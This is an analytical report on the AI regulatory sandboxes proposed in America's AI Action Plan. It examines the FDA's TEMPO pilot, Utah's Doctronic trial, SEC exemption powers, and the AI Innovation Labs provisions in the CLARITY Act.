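# Regulatory sandboxes and AI Centers of Excellence in America's AI Action Plan

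## What the Action Plan proposes and how a regulatory sandbox works

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, makes recommendations to federal agencies under three headings: faster innovation, data centres and power supply for AI, and American leadership in diplomacy and security. One recommendation is to establish regulatory sandboxes for AI. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm tests a product on real users for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and usually with some rules relaxed. The model comes from Britain's financial regulator, which announced a sandbox for financial technology in 2015. It has since spread to self-driving cars and the practice of law. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) cites a count of roughly 100 schemes worldwide by 2023.

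### The recommendation and its gaps

The recommendation is two sentences long in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan's text. The White House asks for "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence" in different parts of the country. Companies old and new, as well as researchers, could use them to "rapidly deploy and test AI tools" if they commit to "open sharing of data and results". Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines and medical devices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, would enable the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards, would support it through its AI evaluations.

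NIST does not approve products or license firms, so it would contribute a way to measure how well a tool works. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asks NIST for guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems themselves, including for compliance with existing law. The FDA could use such an evaluation in a sandbox to measure how often a diagnostic tool errs, but it would still have to decide what error rate to accept.

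The White House proposes these measures because it believes that good AI tools already exist and that the bottleneck is their slow adoption by large, established organisations, especially in fields such as health care. It blames distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulations, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. Its remedy is a "try-first" culture, in which organisations use tools early and learn from the results. Relaxing rules would address the regulatory complexity, but distrust and missing standards call for credible test results that other hospitals or banks can read.

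The recommendation does not state that any agency will waive a rule. It is also separate from the plan's section on red tape, where the White House tells the Office of Management and Budget to work with agencies on revising or repealing regulations that hinder AI. Readers could easily assume that the sandboxes would involve relief from rules, since most sandboxes elsewhere have offered some.

The White House also names no statute under which the FDA or the SEC would act, and sets no deadline. It does not limit how many people a firm may test a product on, or say who compensates people harmed by a test. It gives no budget either, and two days after the plan's release, Mak (2025) noted in *Trump is all-in on AI sandboxes. Do they work?* that the source of funding was unclear.

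The EU's AI Act offers one example of how to fill these gaps. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for damage that their tests cause to others. Draft rules would also require a written plan for each test, with objectives, timelines and safeguards. But in May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027.

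"Open sharing" is the vaguest of these terms. It could mean publication, disclosure to the regulator alone, or exchange among the participants. Data from a hospital trial include patients' records, and a firm's test results may be valuable to its competitors. Ahern (2025) lists confidentiality and the inability to relax legal rules among the concerns of innovators considering the EU's sandboxes. A duty to publish would add to the concern about confidentiality, and firms would have little reason to accept that duty if an American agency also offered no relief from rules.

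The plan does not define "AI Center of Excellence" either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) treats the phrase as another name for a sandbox. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers to sandboxes "and" Centers of Excellence, which suggests that agencies would set up both. The plan itself uses "or", so an agency could arguably carry out the recommendation by opening a research centre, without changing or waiving any rules.

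### Four legal forms

Allen describes the usual sandbox as a limited launch with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement. American law allows several ways to arrange this, though some programmes called sandboxes relax neither rules nor enforcement. To compare these arrangements, suppose a firm has built an app that analyses a photograph of a mole and tells the user whether to see a doctor. In this example, a federal statute bars the app's sale until a regulator has reviewed evidence of its accuracy, and the firm wants to try it on 2,000 people for a year before that review.

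- *Waiver under a statute.* Congress passes a law that lets an agency set rules aside for firms that apply. The firm obtains a decision that the review requirement does not apply to its app for twelve months, and sells the app lawfully. Congress can write conditions into the law, such as a cap on users or a duty to report injuries. States can do the same for their own rules. Utah enacted a sandbox law in 2024, and Mak reports that a company called ElizaChat won approval under it for a 12-month trial of mental health chatbots.
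- *Exemption under existing authority.* The statute that requires the review may already give the regulator exemptive authority, a power to free persons or products from parts of the law. The regulator then exempts the app by order, on conditions, and Congress need not vote. It can go only as far as the statute allows. If the statute has no such clause, this route is closed.
- *Enforcement discretion.* The review requirement stays in force and the firm breaches it, but the regulator states that it will not act as long as the firm keeps to agreed limits. Agencies often do this by letter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's No-Action Letter Policy, which the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) discusses, is an example from finance. Such a promise is quick to give and easy to withdraw, and it does not generally bind anyone else who has a right to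 sue.
- *Supervised testing with no relief from rules.* The firm complies with everything. It might run the app in a clinic where dermatologists examine each patient and never see the app's answer, while the regulator's staff follow the results and advise on what evidence the review will require. The firm gains guidance and data, but no earlier sale. France's data protection authority runs a programme of this type and avoids the word "regulatory" in its name, because participants remain under the full law.

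The choice of form matters a great deal to a user whose melanoma the app misses. In the clinic, a dermatologist has looked at the mole anyway. In the other three cases, the user may have only the app's answer. Relief from a federal review requirement does not by itself settle whether the firm owes damages, so either the legislation or the terms of the test have to settle it.

A White House plan cannot give agencies a waiver power that Congress has not granted. But agencies can use exemptions already in their statutes, decline to enforce rules, or supervise tests. The plan's description of efforts "enabled by regulatory agencies" fits any of these.

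In another part of the plan, the White House recommends that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) invest in testbeds, which are secure, real-world settings where researchers can pilot AI systems and bring them to market, in areas such as farming, transport and health care delivery. A testbed supplies equipment, data and a place to work. Unlike a sandbox, it needs no regulator, and using one does not change the rules that a product must meet.

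### First reactions

Supporters liked the recommendation largely because regulators would learn from it. On the day the plan was released, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, listed it among the plan's best features in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025). Bullock wrote that sandboxes could help AI adoption and build up the capacity of agencies like the FDA and the SEC to govern it.

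*The AI Action Plan* (2025), from the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, goes further and counts sandboxes among the "most underappreciated strengths" of America's AI Action Plan. It argues that they build regulators' technical understanding and reveal risks before a product is widely used. The article also proposes sandboxes in education and child development to test whether AI tutors help and whether AI companions harm children's social lives. Its one existing example, the Coalition for Health AI, is a weak fit. The coalition does useful work developing best practices for AI in health care, but it is not a regulator overseeing a time-limited trial.

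The Foundation for American Innovation expected the most from regulatory relief. It argued that if AI produces a flood of new drug candidates, small adjustments to the FDA's approval process may not be enough, and the agency will need to test a different process in settings "exempt from the regulatory status quo". It described this as regulating differently rather than regulating less. The argument is coherent, but it depends on an exemption that the White House did not include in the recommendation.

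Mak also quotes a technologist who disagrees, the former Google vice-president Lexi Reese. She disputed the premise that firms are waiting for permission, and said that they were "already deploying it without oversight". If she is right, the firms that most need oversight have little reason to apply to a sandbox.

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University who has studied financial sandboxes for years, makes the most developed case against sandboxes in a 2025 article on AI sandboxes in general. She doubts that regulators learn what supporters hope they will. Because firms volunteer, regulators don't see those that designed their products to comply from the start or those that claim the law does not cover them. An agency also gains a stake in the success of the firms it picks and may become their "cheerleader", which makes it less critical and less willing to share bad news with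 other agencies. The independent studies she reviews mostly measure benefits to participating firms, such as the capital they raise, so they leave open whether consumers or regulation gained anything.

Allen's cheaper alternative is an office that only advises firms. She argues that it may teach an agency as much as a sandbox would, while leaving every consumer protection in place. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would require.

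This bears on the two camps' disagreement over whether a regulator learns more by relaxing a rule than by supervising tests under it. For a product like the mole app, Allen has the stronger argument, since a clinic can measure the app's accuracy with all the rules in force. Her argument is weaker where the rule itself is in question, as in the Foundation's drug example, because an agency can hardly find out how a different approval process performs without running one. She also argues that generative AI has shown little public benefit, but this claim relies on the failings of models from 2024 and early 2025 and is less convincing now. Her points about selection and capture do not depend on it.

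### What has followed

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, is the fullest public audit of the plan's progress, with a cut-off of 27 August 2026. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations. The administration had completed a public output, such as a guideline or a programme, for seven of them, partly implemented 54, and had work in progress on nine. The status of the other 33 could not be verified publicly, though agencies may have done work on them that is not public. The audit gives no separate status for the sandbox recommendation, so it could belong to any of the four groups. The audit also reports that the NSF has funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and other fields, but these fall under the plan's separate testbed recommendation.

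Two other lists of work under the Action Plan do not mention a sandbox. In a briefing of 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) matched its current projects to items in the plan but did not include the sandbox item, although the White House had given it a supporting role in that work. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a trade-press survey of the main programmes under the plan, includes a chat and coding platform for civil servants and a scheme for AI exports, but no sandbox. Lists of highlights are weak evidence, but the two omissions, especially NIST's, suggest that the recommendation has not been a priority.

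The closest match to a Center of Excellence is a pair of centres that NIST announced on 22 December 2025. NIST is putting $20 million into them, and the non-profit research organisation MITRE runs both. One develops AI agents to raise manufacturing productivity, and the other works on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. NIST said the centres advance the Action Plan's recommendations but did not single out the one on sandboxes. They are technology centres that fit the name "Center of Excellence" better than the plan's description of one. The announcement does not mention relief from rules or a duty on firms to share their data openly, and no regulator has a role.

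NIST has also started a testing programme called AITE, in which developers can volunteer their models for trials on unseen data. As ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* explains, keeping the data hidden helps prevent a model from scoring well on examples that were in its training set. The first tasks concern image analysis. A sandbox could make good use of these measurements, but it differs from AITE because it tests products on people rather than models on data sets.

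The roundtables that NIST planned with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) are more directly relevant to adoption. They were to cover what holds AI back in health care, finance and education. NIST meant to base a programme of evaluations on the answers and to publish the barriers for other agencies to address. A lack of funding may limit this work. Axios reported an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs $84 million a year to do its share of the Action Plan, compared with an operating budget of $15 million.

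On 20 March 2026 the White House also published legislative recommendations for Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the recommendations are not binding and do not direct any agency to act. The framework has one sentence on sandboxes, which says that Congress "should establish regulatory sandboxes for AI applications" that help American ingenuity and leadership in AI. The framework omits the Centers of Excellence and the commitment to open sharing. The sentence on sandboxes names no agency, but a neighbouring item asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators with expertise in their fields.

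In *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the law firm Jones Day interpreted the sentence as offering regulatory relief, writing that sandboxes let firms test new applications "without facing the full weight of regulatory compliance during development". That describes many sandboxes fairly, but it is not in the White House's text. Congress already had more specific proposals to consider, including the Senate's SANDBOX Act, which would allow waivers across federal agencies, and a proposal for AI Innovation Labs at the financial regulators. The Framework does not endorse either by name.

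## The Food and Drug Administration and AI medical tools

The FDA already runs a programme much like the sandbox in the Action Plan. Its TEMPO pilot, which opened to applicants in January 2026, lets selected firms offer digital health tools to Medicare patients before the agency has authorised those tools. What the pilot adds depends on what the FDA normally requires of medical software and how much testing it already permits.

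### What the law already requires and allows

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The mole app from the earlier example is a device because it tells users whether a mole may be dangerous. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one, even if some people ask it about their moles. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software, including wellness apps and some tools that support doctors' decisions. A decision-support tool is excluded only if the doctor can check the basis for its advice, among other conditions, and tools that analyse medical images are not excluded. JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* notes that the FDA has since updated its guidance on which software counts as a device.

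The FDA's requirements before sale depend on the device's risk. Most low-risk devices need no review. For a moderate-risk device, the firm usually files a 510(k) submission to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, the firm can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the device as a new type. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

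Firms can test unauthorised devices on patients under a statutory investigational device exemption (IDE). If a study poses significant risk, both the FDA and an institutional review board (an independent ethics committee) must approve the plan. For less risky studies, the board's approval is generally enough. Patients normally give informed consent after hearing about the foreseeable risks and the alternatives. The firm may not promote the device as safe or effective, or charge more than it needs to recover its costs.

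So the clinic trial of the mole app, in which a dermatologist examines every patient, doesn't need a sandbox. A sandbox would also let the developer sell the app as part of ordinary care while evidence is still being collected, with more patients and fewer formalities than in a study.

The FDA's power to offer this is less clear. The agency can exempt whole types of moderate-risk device from the 510(k) requirement, but it has no general power to excuse chosen firms from review, so it would have to rely on enforcement discretion. Courts seldom interfere with that discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which concerned the FDA, the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. But a standing programme that favours some firms over their competitors is more open to legal challenge than a single decision. In *You Better Move Fast*, Newberger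 (2025) questioned whether the FDA has statutory authority to let some devices onto the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar ones.

### The Precertification pilot

The FDA had run into the limits of its powers before, with the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which it launched in 2017 to test a different way of overseeing medical software. The FDA usually judges each product, which suits a pacemaker better than an app that changes every few weeks. Under Pre-Cert it would have judged the developer as well. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to use "what we can learn about an organization, rather than just about a product".

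FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes how Pre-Cert was meant to work. The FDA would first appraise a firm's "organizational excellence", including its commitment to patient safety and product quality. It would then decide whether a given product from that firm could go on sale without premarket review or needed a shortened one. After launch, data on real-world performance would show whether the product remained safe and effective.

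The FDA chose nine firms from 103 applicants for its Pre-Cert pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. By 2020 its development roadmap included working out what statutory authority the programme would need. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency concluded that it could not put the approach into practice under its existing powers, and that the new "regulatory paradigm" it wanted for software would require legislation. Pre-Cert then ended without becoming a route to market.

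Silverman, who once led device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the idea with more support from Congress. Congress made a narrower change in December 2022, when it let the FDA authorise a firm's plan for future updates in advance, so that the firm need not file a new submission for each one. The product still has to pass its first review.

Pear went bankrupt in 2023 even though the FDA had authorised several of its treatment apps. Its chief executive blamed insurers' refusal to pay, a problem that faster review would not have solved.

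### How TEMPO works

TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, addresses review and payment together. The FDA announced it on 5 December 2025 alongside ACCESS, a ten-year payment model from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Under ACCESS, CMS makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions, tied to measurable results such as lower blood pressure. Many digital tools have had no Medicare coverage until now. The FDA generally expects tools used to manage these conditions to have its authorisation, and TEMPO gives tools without it a way to be used in ACCESS.

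The FDA's Federal Register notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), sets out the legal terms. A firm asks the FDA to state that it does not intend to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation, the investigational device exemption (IDE) rules, and the regulations on informed consent and institutional review boards. The FDA settles the scope of this enforcement discretion with each firm. The discretion covers only care under ACCESS, so a firm that sold the same tool to other patients would need the usual authorisation.

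The agency plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or roughly 40 in all:

- early cardio-kidney-metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- more advanced ones, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression and anxiety

According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, a device in the pilot must be a finished product for outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision, and it must not pose a potential for serious risk to patients. AI-enabled devices are eligible. The manufacturer must be a domestic entity with a federal tax number and must keep its quality records at a registered US facility.

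Firms must collect data on patient outcomes and share them with the FDA. The agency also suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical analysis plan, and interim reports on adverse events and new risks, for example every six months. In return, it offers "sprint" discussions, in which the two sides try to agree on a specific question within, for example, 45 days.

When the pilot began, Newberger asked whether firms would have to seek authorisation afterwards, and whether quality and registration rules would still apply. The FDA has since answered most of these questions. It expects participants to seek authorisation, register and list their devices, and in general run a compliant quality system. In a training module for firms, an FDA official said that TEMPO "is not intended to replace a marketing submission". But the agency has set no common end date and will discuss a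 timeline with each firm. It also does not explain what happens to patients who rely on a tool that later fails its review.

The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that organisations in ACCESS must obtain "enhanced consent" from patients, which involves telling them that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive certain data. This is a useful safeguard, but it covers less than a full explanation of risks and alternatives, and it does not replace an ethics board's review of the plan.

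The public learns less about the pilot than the FDA does. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) has a table listing each participating device's name, clinical area, intended use and contraindications, and states that the FDA has not evaluated the devices' effectiveness for these uses. The table does not include results or show which rules the FDA has agreed not to enforce for each firm. CMS plans to publish risk-adjusted outcomes under ACCESS in a public directory, but if those figures describe whole care organisations, they may not show how much a particular device contributed.

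This falls short of the "open sharing of data and results" in the Action Plan. The FDA does not present TEMPO as a response to the plan, and does not mention the plan in the notice or on the programme page. In its launch announcement, the agency called the pilot a key component of its Home as a Health Care Hub initiative, which promotes care in people's homes. TEMPO is the closest thing the FDA has to the recommended sandbox, but there is no evidence that the recommendation led to it.

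### The first four products

Admission has been slow. The FDA began following up with applicants in March 2026 and announced the first participant, Dexcom, on 22 July. By 21 August there were four, a tenth of the planned number. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* describes them:

| Firm | Product | Use in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Combines glucose readings with AI insights to help screen for diabetes and improve blood sugar control |
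| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians adjust medication for Stage 2 hypertension |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers therapy for depression or anxiety by telephone, through an AI voice agent |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Smartphone app for depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication |

Becker's classes the Cadence and Limbic products as generative AI, and the consultancy Innolitics describes Dexcom's insights the same way. Cadence's HypertensionOS proposes treatment changes for a clinician to accept or reject, according to Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO*, whereas Limbic's Unpacked conducts therapy itself. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* says Unpacked appears to be the first generative AI device doing substantial clinical work in the United States under such an arrangement.

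Limbic's agent holds 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic says it gave the FDA more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Innolitics found that the other three firms had published little about the design of the studies behind their products.

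These choices go somewhat beyond the pilot's description. At launch the FDA cited "low-acuity" cardiometabolic conditions such as prediabetes, but Stage 2 hypertension is the more severe form of high blood pressure, and Limbic's patients have clinically significant depression or anxiety. Supervision and exclusions reduce the danger. MedTech Dive reports, for example, that SonderMind's app excludes people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Newberger had also noticed a tension with the FDA's recent warnings about unauthorised blood pressure products, in which the agency said that without its clearance there was no assurance they were safe and effective.

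### Utah and Doctronic

Utah's best-known trial goes further, because the AI can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement under its AI sandbox law with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. For the trial, Utah relaxed the rules that normally reserve that decision for a licensed professional. The system covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can issue renewals in that class without prior approval.

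Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company produced this figure itself, and treating urgent care patients is a different task from renewing prescriptions. The main difficulty in renewing a prescription is noticing when a drug that suited the patient last year no longer does, perhaps because of a new illness or a second medicine. The reviews of the first 250 renewals are better evidence because they cover the decisions the AI will make, but they measure agreement with doctors, not whether patients stay well.

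Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law still requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", but it largely leaves licensing to the states, so Utah has some flexibility there. If the renewal software meets the federal definition of a device, however, the FDA's requirements still apply. TEMPO may not help either, because it is for treatment under a clinician's supervision. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, has asked the FDA for joint federal-state sandboxes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*), which could address state and federal rules together.

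### Do the pilots protect patients?

Critics worry that patients bear the risk of tools that nobody has shown to work. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health. Supporters reply that the existing process has drawbacks too. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, argues that the rules predate generative AI and that therapists are in short supply. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes the pilot as a test of whether limited, supervised use can close the gaps between innovation, evidence, authorisation and coverage.

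TEMPO should be fairly good at detecting some kinds of harm. Firms propose how they will report adverse events and new risks, and the FDA can withdraw its discretion if the reports are bad. But detection also depends heavily on the supervising clinician, who may have less time for each patient. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that ACCESS pays fairly low rates, set almost on the assumption that providers will use new technology, and that AI lets Limbic treat far more patients because clinician supply limits it less. Knowing how many patients each clinician oversees and how often clinicians overrule the AI would help, but the FDA does not list either figure among the information it suggests firms provide.

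The pilot is weaker as a test of benefit because the FDA asks for performance goals but not a comparison group. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are worst, and many would improve somewhat anyway, so a fall in depression scores after ten weeks of AI therapy could overstate the therapy's effect. Randomly assigning patients to the AI or to usual care would address this problem, and the IDE rules already allow such trials. The FDA seems aware of the limitation, since it warns firms that they may need more data for their marketing submissions.

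Waiting for authorisation harms patients only if the tool works better than what they would otherwise have had. The argument against delay is therefore strong for Limbic, which has published trials and serves people who may have no therapist. It is harder to assess for firms that have published little. Allen's worry that an agency becomes a "cheerleader" for the firms it selects is also relevant, because the FDA will eventually decide whether to authorise products that it chose for the pilot. The agency has said that admission does not indicate how it will decide.

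Outside the pilot, the FDA has started work on rules for generative AI devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess the devices' risks and monitor them after sale. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the paper proposes no change of policy and does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's legal authority, the question over which Pre-Cert failed. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and firms submitted hundreds of comments.

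Results from TEMPO will probably arrive too late to inform that first round. ACCESS began only in July 2026, and if Dexcom reports every six months, its first interim report would be due around January 2027. CMS is already expanding the payment model, as Landi (2026) reported in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* in September, about two months after the first patients could enrol.

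## The Securities and Exchange Commission and the other financial regulators

The SEC has more legal authority to create a sandbox than the FDA. Its main statutes let it exempt firms and products from many of their requirements, so it could let firms test AI tools under relaxed rules without waiting for Congress. Its chair told senators in February 2026 that the idea interested him, but the SEC does not appear to have opened an AI sandbox since. A bill in Congress sets out a more detailed plan, which would require financial regulators to accept applications for AI tests. Senators added a version of it to a large crypto markets bill, which stalled in September 2026.

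### What the SEC can already do

The SEC's broadest authority to grant exemptions is in section 36 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs brokers, exchanges and trading. The agency can exempt a person, security or transaction from most of the Act, by rule or by order, if the exemption is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest" and consistent with the protection of investors. The statutes on investment funds and investment advisers grant similar powers but also require the exemption to fit the purposes of the statute. Under the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the sale of new securities, the SEC can grant exemptions only by rule, and rulemaking usually takes many months.

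If a record-keeping rule prevented an investment adviser from using an AI agent to answer clients' questions, the SEC could exempt the adviser for a year, on condition that it served no more than 2,000 clients and reported errors monthly. The SEC could count lower fees as a public benefit, but it would also have to explain why the clients would still be protected.

A no-action letter is faster because SEC staff can send one without making the findings that an exemption requires. But it gives the firm less certainty because it does not bind the commissioners.

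### Atkins's proposal

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 12 February 2026, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked SEC Chair Paul Atkins whether the senator's bill on AI testing would give the SEC the tools to foster responsible AI innovation. Atkins spoke of a "sandbox-like environment", and FedScoop (2026) reported that the agency was considering AI sandboxes for entrepreneurs with a focus on investor protection.

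The AI sandbox is separate from the SEC's work on crypto assets. EY's *Senate Banking Committee questions SEC Chair Atkins* (2026) lists the two as different topics of the hearing. The SEC has since pursued a set of crypto rules called Regulation Crypto. Relief of that kind helps a company that sells tokens, whether or not it uses AI, but not a broker with an AI assistant. For AI, the SEC does not seem to have published an exemption, an application process or a list of participants. It already has the power to do all of this, so waiting for Rounds's bill does not fully explain the delay.

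### The AI Innovation Labs bill

Senate bill S. 2528, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), would require seven agencies to open an "AI Innovation Lab" or name an existing office as one. The agencies are the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), the SEC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator of credit unions, and the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The House version, H.R. 4801, covers the same seven, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

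Only firms that one of these agencies regulates may apply, alone or jointly. A start-up that writes AI software for banks would probably need a bank to apply. The product must make substantial use of AI, and insurance is excluded.

The core of an application is the alternative compliance strategy. The firm names a regulation that it wants the agency to waive or modify, proposes another way to comply, and explains how it would manage the risks. It also proposes an end date and limits on the project's size and growth. The agency must approve the application if the firm shows that the project more likely than not meets these requirements and five further tests:

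- It would serve the public interest, improve access to financial products, or promote consumer or investor protection.
- It would bring a business or compliance benefit, such as greater efficiency, innovation or security.
- It would not pose a systemic risk to the financial system.
- It is consistent with the purposes of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.
- It would not pose a national security risk.

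The first test is weaker than the SEC's existing standard. An SEC exemption must always be consistent with investor protection, whereas under the bill a firm could pass by showing that its product improves access to credit. An agency could still refuse a firm that had no effective plan for managing risks, or attach conditions to its approval, but it could not refuse simply because it thought the old rule protected customers better.

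Once a project is approved, the agency can enforce the named regulation only as the alternative strategy provides. The other financial regulators cannot enforce it unless they also approved the application and the strategy gives them a role. All other regulations still apply. The agencies can also still act against fraud and "unsafe or unsound" practices, a term from banking supervision that mostly refers to conduct that endangers a bank's finances.

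An agency could ask a court to halt a project that presents an "immediate danger" to consumers or investors, or only a "risk" to financial markets or national security. Each agency would write its own rules on what happens to firms that break the agreed terms. Those rules would have to let every project run for at least a year, and the bill sets no maximum.

The agencies would report to Congress each year on what they had learned, but only in aggregate. The reports may not name participating firms or include their confidential business information. This is much more restrictive than the "open sharing of data and results" in the Action Plan. A lender could not learn from these reports that a competitor's model had failed, and a borrower could not find out that her bank was running a test.

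### The 240-day clock

Suppose an online lender regulated by the CFPB wants to use an AI model to approve or refuse personal loans. The CFPB's Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main specific reasons. The lender finds this difficult because its model combines hundreds of variables, so it proposes to send a general explanation instead and offer a review by a loan officer. It applies on 1 March 2027.

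The CFPB has 120 days, until 29 June, to approve or deny the application in writing. If it denies the application, it must give its reasons, and it may not take enforcement action over the proposed project for 30 days. It can extend the deadline once by 120 days, to 27 October. If it has not decided by then, the application takes effect automatically.

The default approval applies only when an extension ends, so the bill does not settle what happens if the CFPB neither decides nor extends by 29 June. The bill also does not state the terms of a default approval. Presumably the lender's own proposal would govern, including its limit on the number of borrowers, because the CFPB would have added no conditions. That gives a busy agency a reason to reject a complicated application rather than let the time run out.

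Even with a waiver from Regulation B, the lender would still be bound by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the regulation implements. The Act itself requires specific reasons, and the bill lets firms seek relief from regulations, not statutes. The bill also does not bar lawsuits by borrowers or state attorneys general, so a lender with a waiver might still lose in court. If the lender were a national bank, the Comptroller's office would be its main regulator, and both that office and the CFPB would have to approve the waiver.

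### Into the CLARITY Act

The labs reached the Senate floor as part of the CLARITY Act, a bill to divide oversight of crypto markets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to Citizen Portal's *Senate Banking Committee reports Digital Asset Market Clarity Act after contentious markup* (2026), an automated summary of the committee's meeting on 14 May, senators voted 15 to 9 to adopt Rounds's amendment adding the labs to the bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) describes the text that Senate Republicans released on 22 July, which merged the work of two committees.

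Section 10509 of that text, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, repeats most of Rounds's bill, including the 240-day deadline. The biggest change is the removal of the SEC. The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), an official summary, lists only the other six agencies and does not explain the omission. Firms also could not apply until a year after enactment. The agencies keep their power to act against market manipulation as well as fraud, and may ask applicants for more information up to the deadline, but the text has no provision for pausing the deadline when they do.

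The SEC would instead share a different sandbox with the CFTC, under section 10501. It is mainly a home for new financial technology, but the version of the bill that the committee reported in June, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), counts AI among the technologies that qualify. The July text gives the two schemes very different limits:

| | AI Innovation Labs (section 10509) | CFTC-SEC Micro-Innovation Sandbox (section 10501) |
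|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Any firm that one of the six agencies regulates | US firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue |
| Size of a test | Applicant proposes limits; agency may add more | At most $20 million of customers' and investors' money |
| Number of tests | No cap | 20 approvals a year for each commission |
| Length | At least one year | At most two years, plus a possible third |
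| Public information | Aggregate reports to Congress, without names | Firms post their applications and updates online, minus confidential details |

Section 10501 also barred exemptions from fraud laws and from any law not specific to securities or commodities. If a firm broke its conditions, the two commissions could expel it without first going to court. Section 10501 is much closer than section 10509 to the usual idea of a sandbox, a small and temporary test that outsiders can follow. Under section 10509, a large bank could run a test on millions of customers if its regulator agreed or failed to answer.

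### The sponsors and the coalition

A bipartisan group of four senators, including Rounds, reintroduced the labs bill in July 2025 after an earlier version failed to pass. They presented it as consistent with the week-old Action Plan. Rounds said that the industry had used AI for decades but still needed a place to innovate, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers renew push for enforcement-free AI testing at financial agencies*. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, argued that good regulation needs "guardrails that are informed by real-life use cases". This is a common argument for sandboxes, that they help regulators learn. It would be stronger if the sponsors had named a regulation that stops banks from using AI well.

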